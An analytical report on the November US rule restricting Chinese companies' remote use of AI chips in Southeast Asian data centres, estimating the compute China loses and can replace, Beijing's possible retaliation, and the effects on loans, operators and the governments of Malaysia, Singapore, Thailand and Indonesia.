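| Chip | Peak at 4 bits (trillion operations a second) | Peak at 8 bits | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | – | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | – | 1,979 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | about 4,500 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

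Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip may therefore be reasonable value for a Chinese company that wants to answer users' requests, but it is much worse value for one that wants to train a large model.

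China's restrictions on exporting personal data also favour running models at home.

This division of work gives developers one way to reduce the loss. A company that uses Nvidia chips in China to answer requests can move that work to Huawei chips, provided it can get them, and use the Nvidia chips for training.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. They amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. That is more than all the compute Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia by most estimates, but only part of it is suitable for training:

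| Chip | 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill. The other 750,000 chips are equivalent to roughly 490,000 H100s, if a 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, as in ChinaTalk's count, and a 950DT counts as half of one. The older 910C is the stronger chip on this measure. Huawei gave the 950 smaller processors, probably because a smaller piece of silicon is less likely to contain a defect.

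The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI calculates that chips using only Chinese HBM would supply about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, hardly more than Huawei's total output in 2026.

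The supply of processors looks less tight than the supply of memory. SemiAnalysis conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of AI processors a year. But Garcia Herrero points out that AI chip designers have to compete for it with phone and car chipmakers. Beijing could order SMIC to put AI first, leaving fewer chips for China's phones and cars, but the extra processors would be of little use for training without the memory to go with them.

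Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith gave a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than double the top of that range. Part of the gap may come from the 950PR, which Huawei can make without HBM.

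Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, adds little computing power. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of its Siyuan 590 and Huawei's 950DT at 55% to 75% below the H100's. ChinaTalk counted about 170,000 Cambricon chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Cambricon also needs memory from the same Chinese suppliers as Huawei, so some of its growth may reduce Huawei's output.

Software quality may matter as much as chip quality. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Developers have made some progress since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training.

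Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips from the 950 series, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But on paper those 8,192 chips equal only about 4,000 H100s, and chips at opposite ends of the system have to share slower connections. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much the slower connections delay a large training run.

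Chinese companies would have bought most of Huawei's 2026 output even without the controls on Southeast Asian data centres, so those chips do not replace the computing capacity lost there. Developers can make up for some of the loss only with chips from extra production or chips moved from less valuable work.

### H200s under licence

The H200 is a better substitute for training. It has about twice the 8-bit speed of a 950DT and slightly more memory bandwidth, and Chinese engineers already know Nvidia's software. King writes that US licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips. A customer that linked all 75,000 and ran them at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. Nine customers with full allowances would together have almost as many H100-equivalents as Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, by Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk.

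It is unclear how many H200s have arrived, and orders were still awaiting regulatory decisions when Zakaria made his count. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, but it is unclear from the purchase whether those chips had entered China legally.

The January 2026 terms could also limit how many chips reach China. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers, so if American buyers lose interest in the H200, Nvidia can send fewer to China. The notice also requires that production for China not take factory capacity from American buyers. Beijing may refuse some of the chips too. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes Beijing as trying to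 give up US chips to become self-reliant.

### Renting in other countries or in the United States

The remote-access control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so a developer that moves from Malaysia to Japan or Finland is still subject to it. Tencent's reported 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero writes that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

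Moving to Japan or Finland still has an advantage, because the destination licence does not cover either country. An operator there can import new chips without asking BIS for a licence, as long as it does not know it will supply Chinese companies above the threshold. Small rentals from several such operators would help Chinese developers with inference and experiments, but hardly with a large training run.

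Data centres inside the United States offer far more, and the rule seems to leave them out. Tan explained in May 2026 that BIS has few tools there because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. Chinese developers could use the same Blackwell chips there as in Johor, or newer ones.

There is plenty of hardware, but Chinese developers have to compete with everyone else who wants it. King's upper bound assumes about 9 million H100-equivalents for hire worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States. In an article on Chinese plans to rent Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, Tom's Hardware expected limited allocations and queues, although developers that found enough systems could train without much trouble.

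The political risk is probably greater than the technical one. A Chinese company that signs a five-year lease in Virginia has to assume that the US government can find out what it is doing, and that the Commerce Department may be able to end the lease if the Remote Access Security Act passes.

Rhodium Group also considers the opposite policy, in which President Trump sends Chinese demand to American cloud companies as part of a wider bargain with Beijing. Chinese developers would then lose little training capability, while the operators in Southeast Asia would lose their tenants. Washington would gain more oversight of the work and could cut it off later, but Chinese AI would not slow much in the meantime.

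### Smuggled chips

Smugglers can supply the best chips, but not in the quantities the largest tenants use. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, up from 140,000 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, replacing the compute that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia would take more than two years, even if none of those chips would have been smuggled if the rentals had continued.

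The market had tightened before the rule. Reuters reported that traders were stockpiling restricted chips because buyers feared a crackdown, and Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters because Nvidia will not service them. ChinaTalk does not settle how well other engineers can repair them.

Much of the known smuggling runs through Southeast Asia, where shipments now need a destination licence, so the rule may reduce the supply of smuggled chips just as demand for them grows. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion of servers bought by a company in the region, alleging that a substantial portion went to China. None of the defendants has been convicted. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips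 in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

### More efficient training and distillation

A developer that loses a quarter of its chips can do the same amount of work if it gets a third more out of each remaining chip (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Gains of this size are possible. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that Chinese developers have responded to scarce compute by making models cheaper to run, partly by accepting lower accuracy. It cites an Epoch AI comparison in which Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months, although American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres in 2025.

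But Chinese developers would have looked for efficiency gains even without the rule, so only the extra gains that the shortage causes can offset the loss. American developers can also adopt published methods and apply them to more chips, so efficiency may keep a Chinese laboratory productive without bringing it closer to its American competitors.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer's own model then does not need to make millions of attempts to find good answers, because the stronger model's owner has already done much of the expensive computing, probably on American chips. The developer can start within days and pay by the token, unless the owner blocks its accounts.

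Distillation still needs a capable model to learn from, so somebody has to pre-train one. It works best for abilities that the stronger model already has. It can help a developer catch up using less computing power, but a developer that wants to take the lead eventually has to run its own experiments, which need chips.

### How the loss depends on replacement

Suppose the rule closes the whole region to Chinese companies and removes 680,000 H100-equivalents, the regional figure derived from Zakaria's count. If developers replace a share r of it with equally useful compute:

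net loss = 680,000 × (1 − r)

With no replacement, China loses 24% of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its loss of training capability is larger, because Chinese laboratories rarely pre-train on domestic chips and the H20 is slow at training. ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough count of the chips that suit training:

| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
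| A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally | 217,000 |
| Total | 1,695,000 |

The region has 40% of this total. If the total would otherwise double every year, losing half of it would set Chinese developers back a year, and losing 40% would set them back about nine months.

| Share replaced | Net loss in H100-equivalents | Loss of all compute | Loss of compute suited to training | Setback |
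|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 680,000 | 24% | 40% | 9 months |
| 25% | 510,000 | 18% | 30% | 6 months |
| 50% | 340,000 | 12% | 20% | 4 months |
| 75% | 170,000 | 6% | 10% | 2 months |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |

If three developers each received 75,000 H200s, they would replace 225,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the loss, and the setback would shrink to about five months. If Chinese companies also rented 115,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, they would replace half the loss in total, without Huawei making any more chips.

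These setbacks are in compute, and the delay to models could be shorter or longer. The scenario probably overstates the immediate loss, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule exempts recommender systems. But it leaves out the growth in renting by Chinese companies, which were expected to rent far more by the end of 2027.

Some developers would also lose more than others. ByteDance's forecast cluster with Oracle accounts for most of the compute in the region, and 75,000 H200s would replace only 12% of it. Licences for Tencent would raise China's total compute without helping ByteDance. A smaller laboratory such as Moonshot could replace its whole reported cluster with a third of one customer's allowance, or somewhat more than a third if the cluster consisted of Blackwells.

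Rhodium Group's scenarios cover a wider set of policies. If Washington strictly enforced the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use. If it channelled Chinese demand to American cloud companies, American compute would be 7 times as large. For the same American total, Chinese firms would therefore have about 42% less compute under strict enforcement than in the cloud scenario (1 − 7/12). The November rule alone would reduce their compute by less, because it leaves the H200 licences in place.

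### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls hurt China in the short term but help it in the long term. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, sets out a version in which the most important advances in AI are ten or more years away. On this view, China will probably have its own advanced chipmaking by then, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia sales. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that the controls have already promoted self-reliance and pushed Chinese companies to make progress with less hardware.

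Epoch AI describes how this could happen with software. When developers cannot get Nvidia chips, they run more of their work on Huawei's. They find faults, which Huawei fixes, and Huawei learns what its next chip needs. Better chips then attract more developers. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. That preference supports the critics' case, because the best Chinese engineers are not improving Huawei's software while they train models in Johor.

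Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would pay for a chip industry with or without them. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China as aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chip production is the real limit. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

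More customers can improve Huawei's software fairly quickly, but they can't do much for its chip output in the next year or two, because Huawei is short of memory rather than orders. Higher demand could still persuade CXMT and its investors to expand memory production, though the effect would appear towards 2030. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times the 2026 figure.

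Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 help to test the critics' argument. They give American compute as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are entirely right and strict controls are the only reason that Chinese production grows quickly, the American lead in 2030 would be five times with or without the controls. The controls would give the United States a larger lead until then, but after 2030 China would have a chip industry that Washington could no longer cut off. The critics' case is therefore strongest for people who expect the decisive period in AI to come after 2030, and weak for those who expect it in the next few years.

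### Beijing's possible response

BIS released the rule days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

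China's strongest lever is its dominance in rare earths, metals needed to make cars, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls on products that contained even traces of some of them, then suspended the controls a month later as part of a trade truce. The suspension was originally due to end on 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025), but Garcia Herrero writes that the truce now ends on 10 January 2027.

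Beijing has retaliated during the truce before. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. China responded by placing ten American companies, two of them in the rare-earth business, on its export control list and barring 46 from government procurement, the South China Morning Post reported. The response was limited, and China can still carry out the larger threat.

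China could also pressure the companies that comply with the US rule. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes April 2026 regulations that let Chinese authorities act against foreign companies whose "discriminatory measures" undermine China's supply chains. A data-centre operator that evicts Chinese tenants to satisfy BIS might fit that description. If it also does business in China, the US could penalise it for keeping the tenants and China could penalise it for evicting them.

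The truce ends more than five weeks before existing operators need their licences on 17 February, so Beijing can bargain over the rule before most tenants have to leave. Washington could make a concession without repealing anything, because BIS reviews the applications case by case and could approve more of them. ByteDance and Alibaba might then keep much of their compute in the region. Rhodium Group thinks the Trump administration will probably settle on a muddled course between strict controls and a bargain, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

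## What the controls cost the host countries and how they have responded

Data-centre operators in the hub states have loans to repay, so they cannot wait for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement. In the first three weeks after BIS announced the rule, most of the reported damage was delays. Nvidia reportedly paused shipments and banks held up loans worth billions of dollars. Malaysia told its operators to comply with the rule, while Singapore began asking Washington how its companies could keep getting the chips.

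### How a licence problem becomes a loan problem

Southeast Asia's data centres depend on borrowed money more than American ones do. In the United States, companies built 48% of operating capacity for their own use, and the largest of them pay for it from cash flow, bonds and private credit. Garcia Herrero puts the share in Southeast Asia at 16%. The other 84% is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building and power and tenants install the machines. These landlords borrow mainly from banks.

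Many of the tenants are neoclouds, companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing power. A neocloud usually borrows too, so its loan for the chips and the landlord's loan for the building may both depend on one Chinese customer's payments.

If the neocloud cannot get a licence it needs, the seller cannot ship the chips, and the bank may also refuse to release the loan. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith expects some lenders to demand a US licence before a borrower can draw on a loan to buy chips, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report. Without chips, the neocloud cannot serve its customer and has little use for the building. The landlord may collect an exit fee, but Purush points out that it could still owe money for reserved electricity, construction and interest. The landlord will then probably postpone or cancel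 its next building.

Lenders commonly check how well a borrower's income covers its loan payments:

coverage = (rent − running costs) ÷ loan payments

Suppose that each year a cloud operator collects $130 million in rent, spends $30 million on running costs and owes its lenders $70 million. These figures are invented, and the running costs stay fixed for simplicity.

| What happens | Rent | Left after running costs | Coverage |
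|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants stay | $130 million | $100 million | 1.43 |
| All tenants stay but pay 7% less | $121 million | $91 million | 1.30 |
| Tenants who pay 32% of the rent leave | $88 million | $58 million | 0.83 |
| Tenants who pay 80% of the rent leave | $26 million | –$4 million | Below zero |

The 7% matches a recent fall in the price of renting a B300, and the 32% is the China-linked share of live capacity in the hub states. If coverage falls below 1, the operator has to draw on its reserves, get more money from its owners or default. It can therefore tolerate lower prices much better than empty racks, and its survival depends on how quickly it can replace the tenants who leave.

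### Investment, loans and operators at risk

Malaysia has the most at stake, measured by approved investment. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about $29 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, across 86 projects. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved.

Approval only permits investment, and much of this money may never arrive. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in early November that Malaysia's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than the roughly 20,000 megawatts all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its 2024 peak. Some of the 117 are still under construction, and Malaysia was unlikely to build and fill all of them even without the rule.

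Approvals had also slowed before BIS acted. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) gives RM95.8 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, about 42% below the first half's quarterly average of RM47.9 billion. A few large projects can cause a swing of that size. Still, comparing approvals in early 2027 with those in early 2026 will overstate the effect of the rule.

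Lenders' exposure is easier to measure, though the records are incomplete. According to Garcia Herrero, data centres in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion since 2023 in syndicated loans, which are shared among several banks.

| Lenders | Share of the loans | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
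| Others and unidentified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

She identifies only $3.6 billion of the total as going to projects that get over 80% of their revenue from China-linked sources, and she attributes this low figure to scarce data. The figure also leaves out projects that get, say, half their revenue from Chinese tenants and could still default if those tenants left.

Some of the lending bypasses the operators. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance that would total about $29.5 billion and was reportedly for data centres in the region. Their pledge is more than three times Chinese banks' share of the $48 billion, so most of it must lie outside that total. If ByteDance cannot use the data centres, it can still repay the banks from its profits elsewhere, whereas a Malaysian landlord may have only rent with which to repay its loans.

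Garcia Herrero considers Bridge Data Centres and DayOne the most exposed operators. Together they hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their main link to China is ByteDance. She writes that the controls hurt China-linked operators both through their tenants, who need licences, and through their own chip purchases, which the exemption for US-headquartered companies does not cover.

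The second point is less certain for Bridge because its backer, Bain Capital, is an American private equity firm. If Bain counts as Bridge's ultimate parent, the exemption might cover chips shipped to Bridge. It would not help much if the tenants, or neoclouds serving them, buy the chips. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero writes that all of them are considering a sale. Buyers will now probably offer less.

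### Effects since 16 November

BIS released the rule on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% the next day, though this was a low point within the day's trading and not a lasting loss. The company lays underground cables and builds substations, so investors evidently expected contractors as well as data-centre operators to lose business.

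On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four hub states. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), says the newspaper relied on three people and could not establish whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment. Two days after the Financial Times report, an industry insider told Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) that the suspension was temporary, but this person may have been repeating that report.

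A complete halt would go further than the rule requires, since the rule exempts American buyers and some shipments already on their way. Neither account mentions Nvidia making an exception for these. Nvidia may have stopped everything while it worked out which orders were lawful. If so, the pause could end for some customers within weeks.

Operators with idle chips have started to look for Western customers. Ronit Jain, who runs the New York start-up Liquid Compute, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) relays his remarks from Bloomberg. Jain named no sellers or buyers. He has a commercial interest in the story because he is building an exchange for this kind of trade, but he also sees more of the market than most people do.

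On Liquid Compute's index, the rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, the 7% fall used in the table above. Some of that fall may have come before the rule, and the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which should help operators who already have chips find new customers. In Shenzhen, a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market. Rents outside China can fall while chips inside it remain very expensive, because the rule makes it harder for Chinese customers to use the spare capacity abroad.

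The best-documented effects are on loans. Bloomberg reported on 25 November that lenders had slowed four loans worth $7.8 billion in total, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. He describes three of them:

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders are waiting for further checks |
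| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing it |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank has declined to take part |

Bridge accounts for about 85% of the $7.8 billion, so the total mostly reflects one deal rather than lending in general. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. With such a clause, the banks can punish a breach even if BIS never finds out.

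The largest reported case in Indonesia is harder to attribute to the rule. Zankore, a neocloud that the telecoms company Indosat is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to buy Nvidia chips. Its lenders now want to know whether the chips can legally enter Indonesia and serve remote users there. AsiaOne reports that the banks' attempt to share the loan with other lenders has stalled and that Zankore has not drawn any of the money.

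But the banks had already missed their end-of-October target for completing the deal, more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they were also waiting for Nvidia to settle the terms of a guarantee. For six years, Nvidia would buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity that Zankore could not sell. This would protect the banks if Zankore had too few customers, but it would do little for them if BIS refused the licence, because Zankore would then have no chips and no capacity to sell.

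The rule also affects loans outside the hub states. Lenders have asked whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site in South Korea meant to serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The remote-access control applies in South Korea too, even to an American company.

### What lenders and developers expect

The larger losses are still forecasts. Faisal reports that Singapore loan bankers expect lending for AI chips in the region to slow for six to twelve months. S&P Global Ratings thinks operators and lenders would remain cautious even if Washington reversed the rule immediately. They have reason to be cautious because, as Wen notes, US lawmakers want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

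The most pessimistic estimate comes from a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, now in Shanghai, who told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity Southeast Asian operators have signed for "may not happen". He explained that operators often reserve electricity long before they have customers, because the possible profit exceeds the penalty for not using it. If so, some of the capacity that disappears would have been speculative from the start. One anonymous person's estimate is weak evidence for such a large number, but his explanation is plausible.

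Other data centres may escape most of the damage. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the risk is uneven because Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping. The rule's exemption for recommender systems protects some of that work. An AI-chip specialist quoted by Yicai Global was more pessimistic about the rest, arguing that the region cannot use all of its data centres' potential output if they stop supplying China.

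Lending was growing quickly before the rule appeared. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures cited by AsiaOne. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total cannot show whether banks are pulling back. Bankers and analysts who spoke to Reuters said banks were not, because lending to the right borrowers is still profitable.

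### Whether US cloud companies will fill the space

US cloud companies can still ship chips to the hub states without a destination licence. An American company could lease an empty hall from DayOne and install its own servers, or rent a neocloud's existing chips for American customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had already pledged about $17 billion to Malaysia by the end of 2024.

If an American cloud company brings its own chips, the landlord recovers its rent, but the neocloud that lost its Chinese customer still has a loan to repay. The neocloud needs customers who will rent the chips it already has.

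American demand also depends on President Trump, who threatened on 20 November to put "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad. The rule, which favours those same companies in Southeast Asia, had taken effect the day before. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump admitted he had not yet told his officials about the idea. He did not say how the tax would work or when it would start.

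Kenanga Research, a Malaysian investment research house, estimates that US cloud companies could move about 36% of their overseas capacity home, according to Xinhua. They would have to keep the rest abroad because some customers need nearby servers, some governments restrict where data can go, and the United States is short of electricity. If the same share applied in Malaysia, about 10% of the country's planned capacity would be at risk. The two percentages imply that US cloud companies account for about 28% of that planned capacity (10 ÷ 36).

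China-linked companies, by comparison, account for more than 45% of live capacity in Malaysia, although the earlier figure covers planned data centres. Even so, American companies would probably have to expand well beyond their existing plans to replace every Chinese tenant, and their president is threatening to tax them for expanding. They are more likely to take the best sites, with power and good connections, and leave the weaker operators without tenants.

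### Malaysia

Malaysia started to cooperate well before the November rule. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry used a clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers unlisted goods when a trader knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. Traders must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice.

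Washington had given Malaysia strong reasons to act. Earlier that month Trump had threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, and Bloomberg had reported that his administration was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. The permit addresses the diversion of chips but not the renting of chips that stay in Malaysia.

The trade agreement that Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 went further. Malaysia agreed to align with US export controls on sensitive technology and to keep its companies from undermining them, for example by supplying technology that American companies may not supply. At the time, US controls hardly restricted renting chips. If the commitment also covers later controls, Malaysia may have promised to support a rule on renting that it had not seen.

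It is doubtful whether this commitment binds Malaysia. Both governments had to complete their domestic procedures before the agreement could take effect. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind Trump's emergency tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for making concessions. But Washington can still impose tariffs under other laws, including on semiconductors, one of Malaysia's main exports.

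On 12 November, a few days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could cover the renting that the 2025 permit misses.

Johari said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also quotes him as saying that it would give investors "clear direction", an unusually warm response to new restrictions on his own country. Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had communicated the requirements. It had also asked the US embassy and trade officials to explain the licensing and the treatment of services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification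 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

He was less accommodating about past conduct. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, could not "simply accuse" them, and would need to see names and shipping documents before it acted.

The following week, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry responded within about a day by having its investment agency tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia asked for more than the US listing requires by including floor space and other services.

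The instruction affects important businesses. One of the seven companies is Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), an article in The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that another of them, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, one of Malaysia's largest groups.

### Singapore

Singapore responded more cautiously. Its digital and trade ministries said they were studying the rule and consulting companies and US authorities, but they did not tell operators to drop Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that the ministries were also looking for ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the technology.

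This is consistent with how Singapore has acted before, when it prosecuted people for lying to suppliers but not for breaching US export rules. Singapore made no commitment like the one Malaysia made in a 2025 tariff agreement, although in December 2025 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI. If it hoped that joining would make chips easier to get, the destination licence must have disappointed it.

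Singapore is exposed through its banks as well as its data centres. DBS arranged the Aolani loan, and United Overseas Bank is one of Zankore's lenders. Faisal reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks are reviewing their data-centre clients. The government can therefore say little in public while Singapore's banks make borrowers follow the US rule. The banks' reviews also affect projects in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singapore has no authority over operators.

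### Thailand

Thailand has bet heavily on Chinese investment. This year it approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) TikTok project to add servers in the country, according to Yicai Global. The project is worth more than four-fifths of all the data-centre and cloud-computing investment Malaysia approved in nine months. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also have cloud centres in Thailand.

TikTok could use much of this capacity to recommend videos, a use the remote-access control exempts, but a Thai operator would still need a destination licence for the chips.

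In October 2025 Thailand and the United States published a framework for a trade agreement in which they promised to cooperate on export controls. Its wording is much looser than Malaysia's and includes no specific rule that Thailand must follow. Yicai Global's account of the regional slowdown describes Thai approvals for Chinese companies but quotes no Thai official on the new rule. Those approvals reflect what Thailand wanted before November, so they don't establish whether it will now ask TikTok's suppliers who uses their chips.

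### Indonesia

Indonesia made a similar promise to cooperate on export controls in a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, and the two countries signed a full trade agreement in February 2026. Indonesia also joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China, in January 2025.

Indonesia's response to the rule has so far been visible mainly through Indosat. The company earned money from a Chinese tenant, INF Tech, which rented servers that Indosat had bought. Indosat is now one of Zankore's developers, with Nvidia as a partner. Like Indonesia, it would like to do business with both China and the United States, but Zankore's lenders are asking about remote users before they release any money. AsiaOne's report on the loan contains no comment from the Indonesian government.

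### Compliance and hedging

Malaysia is both complying and hedging. It has told operators to obey the rule and has acted against the companies that Washington named, but it has not told operators to turn away Chinese tenants in general, and it still welcomes Chinese investment. A deputy minister announced a Huawei-based AI project in May 2025, although the government soon distanced itself from the announcement. Singapore complies more quietly and bargains for access. The evidence from Thailand and Indonesia is mostly deals and promises made before the rule. These look like hedging, but they give little indication of how either government will treat an operator that breaks the rule.

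American leverage explains most of the compliance. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington can withhold the chips that make its data centres worth building, raise tariffs, and add further restrictions. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. International banks have reason to follow the rule whatever a host government prefers, because they also do business in the United States.

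China's leverage explains why none of the four governments has gone further. China provides tenants, investment and a huge export market, and it objects when a neighbour aligns too closely with the United States. In November 2025 its Commerce Ministry expressed "grave concerns" about Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States. A Malaysian minister can defend telling companies to follow the law of the country that makes their chips, but would find it much harder to justify to Beijing a ban on Chinese tenants whom US law still allowed Malaysia to serve.

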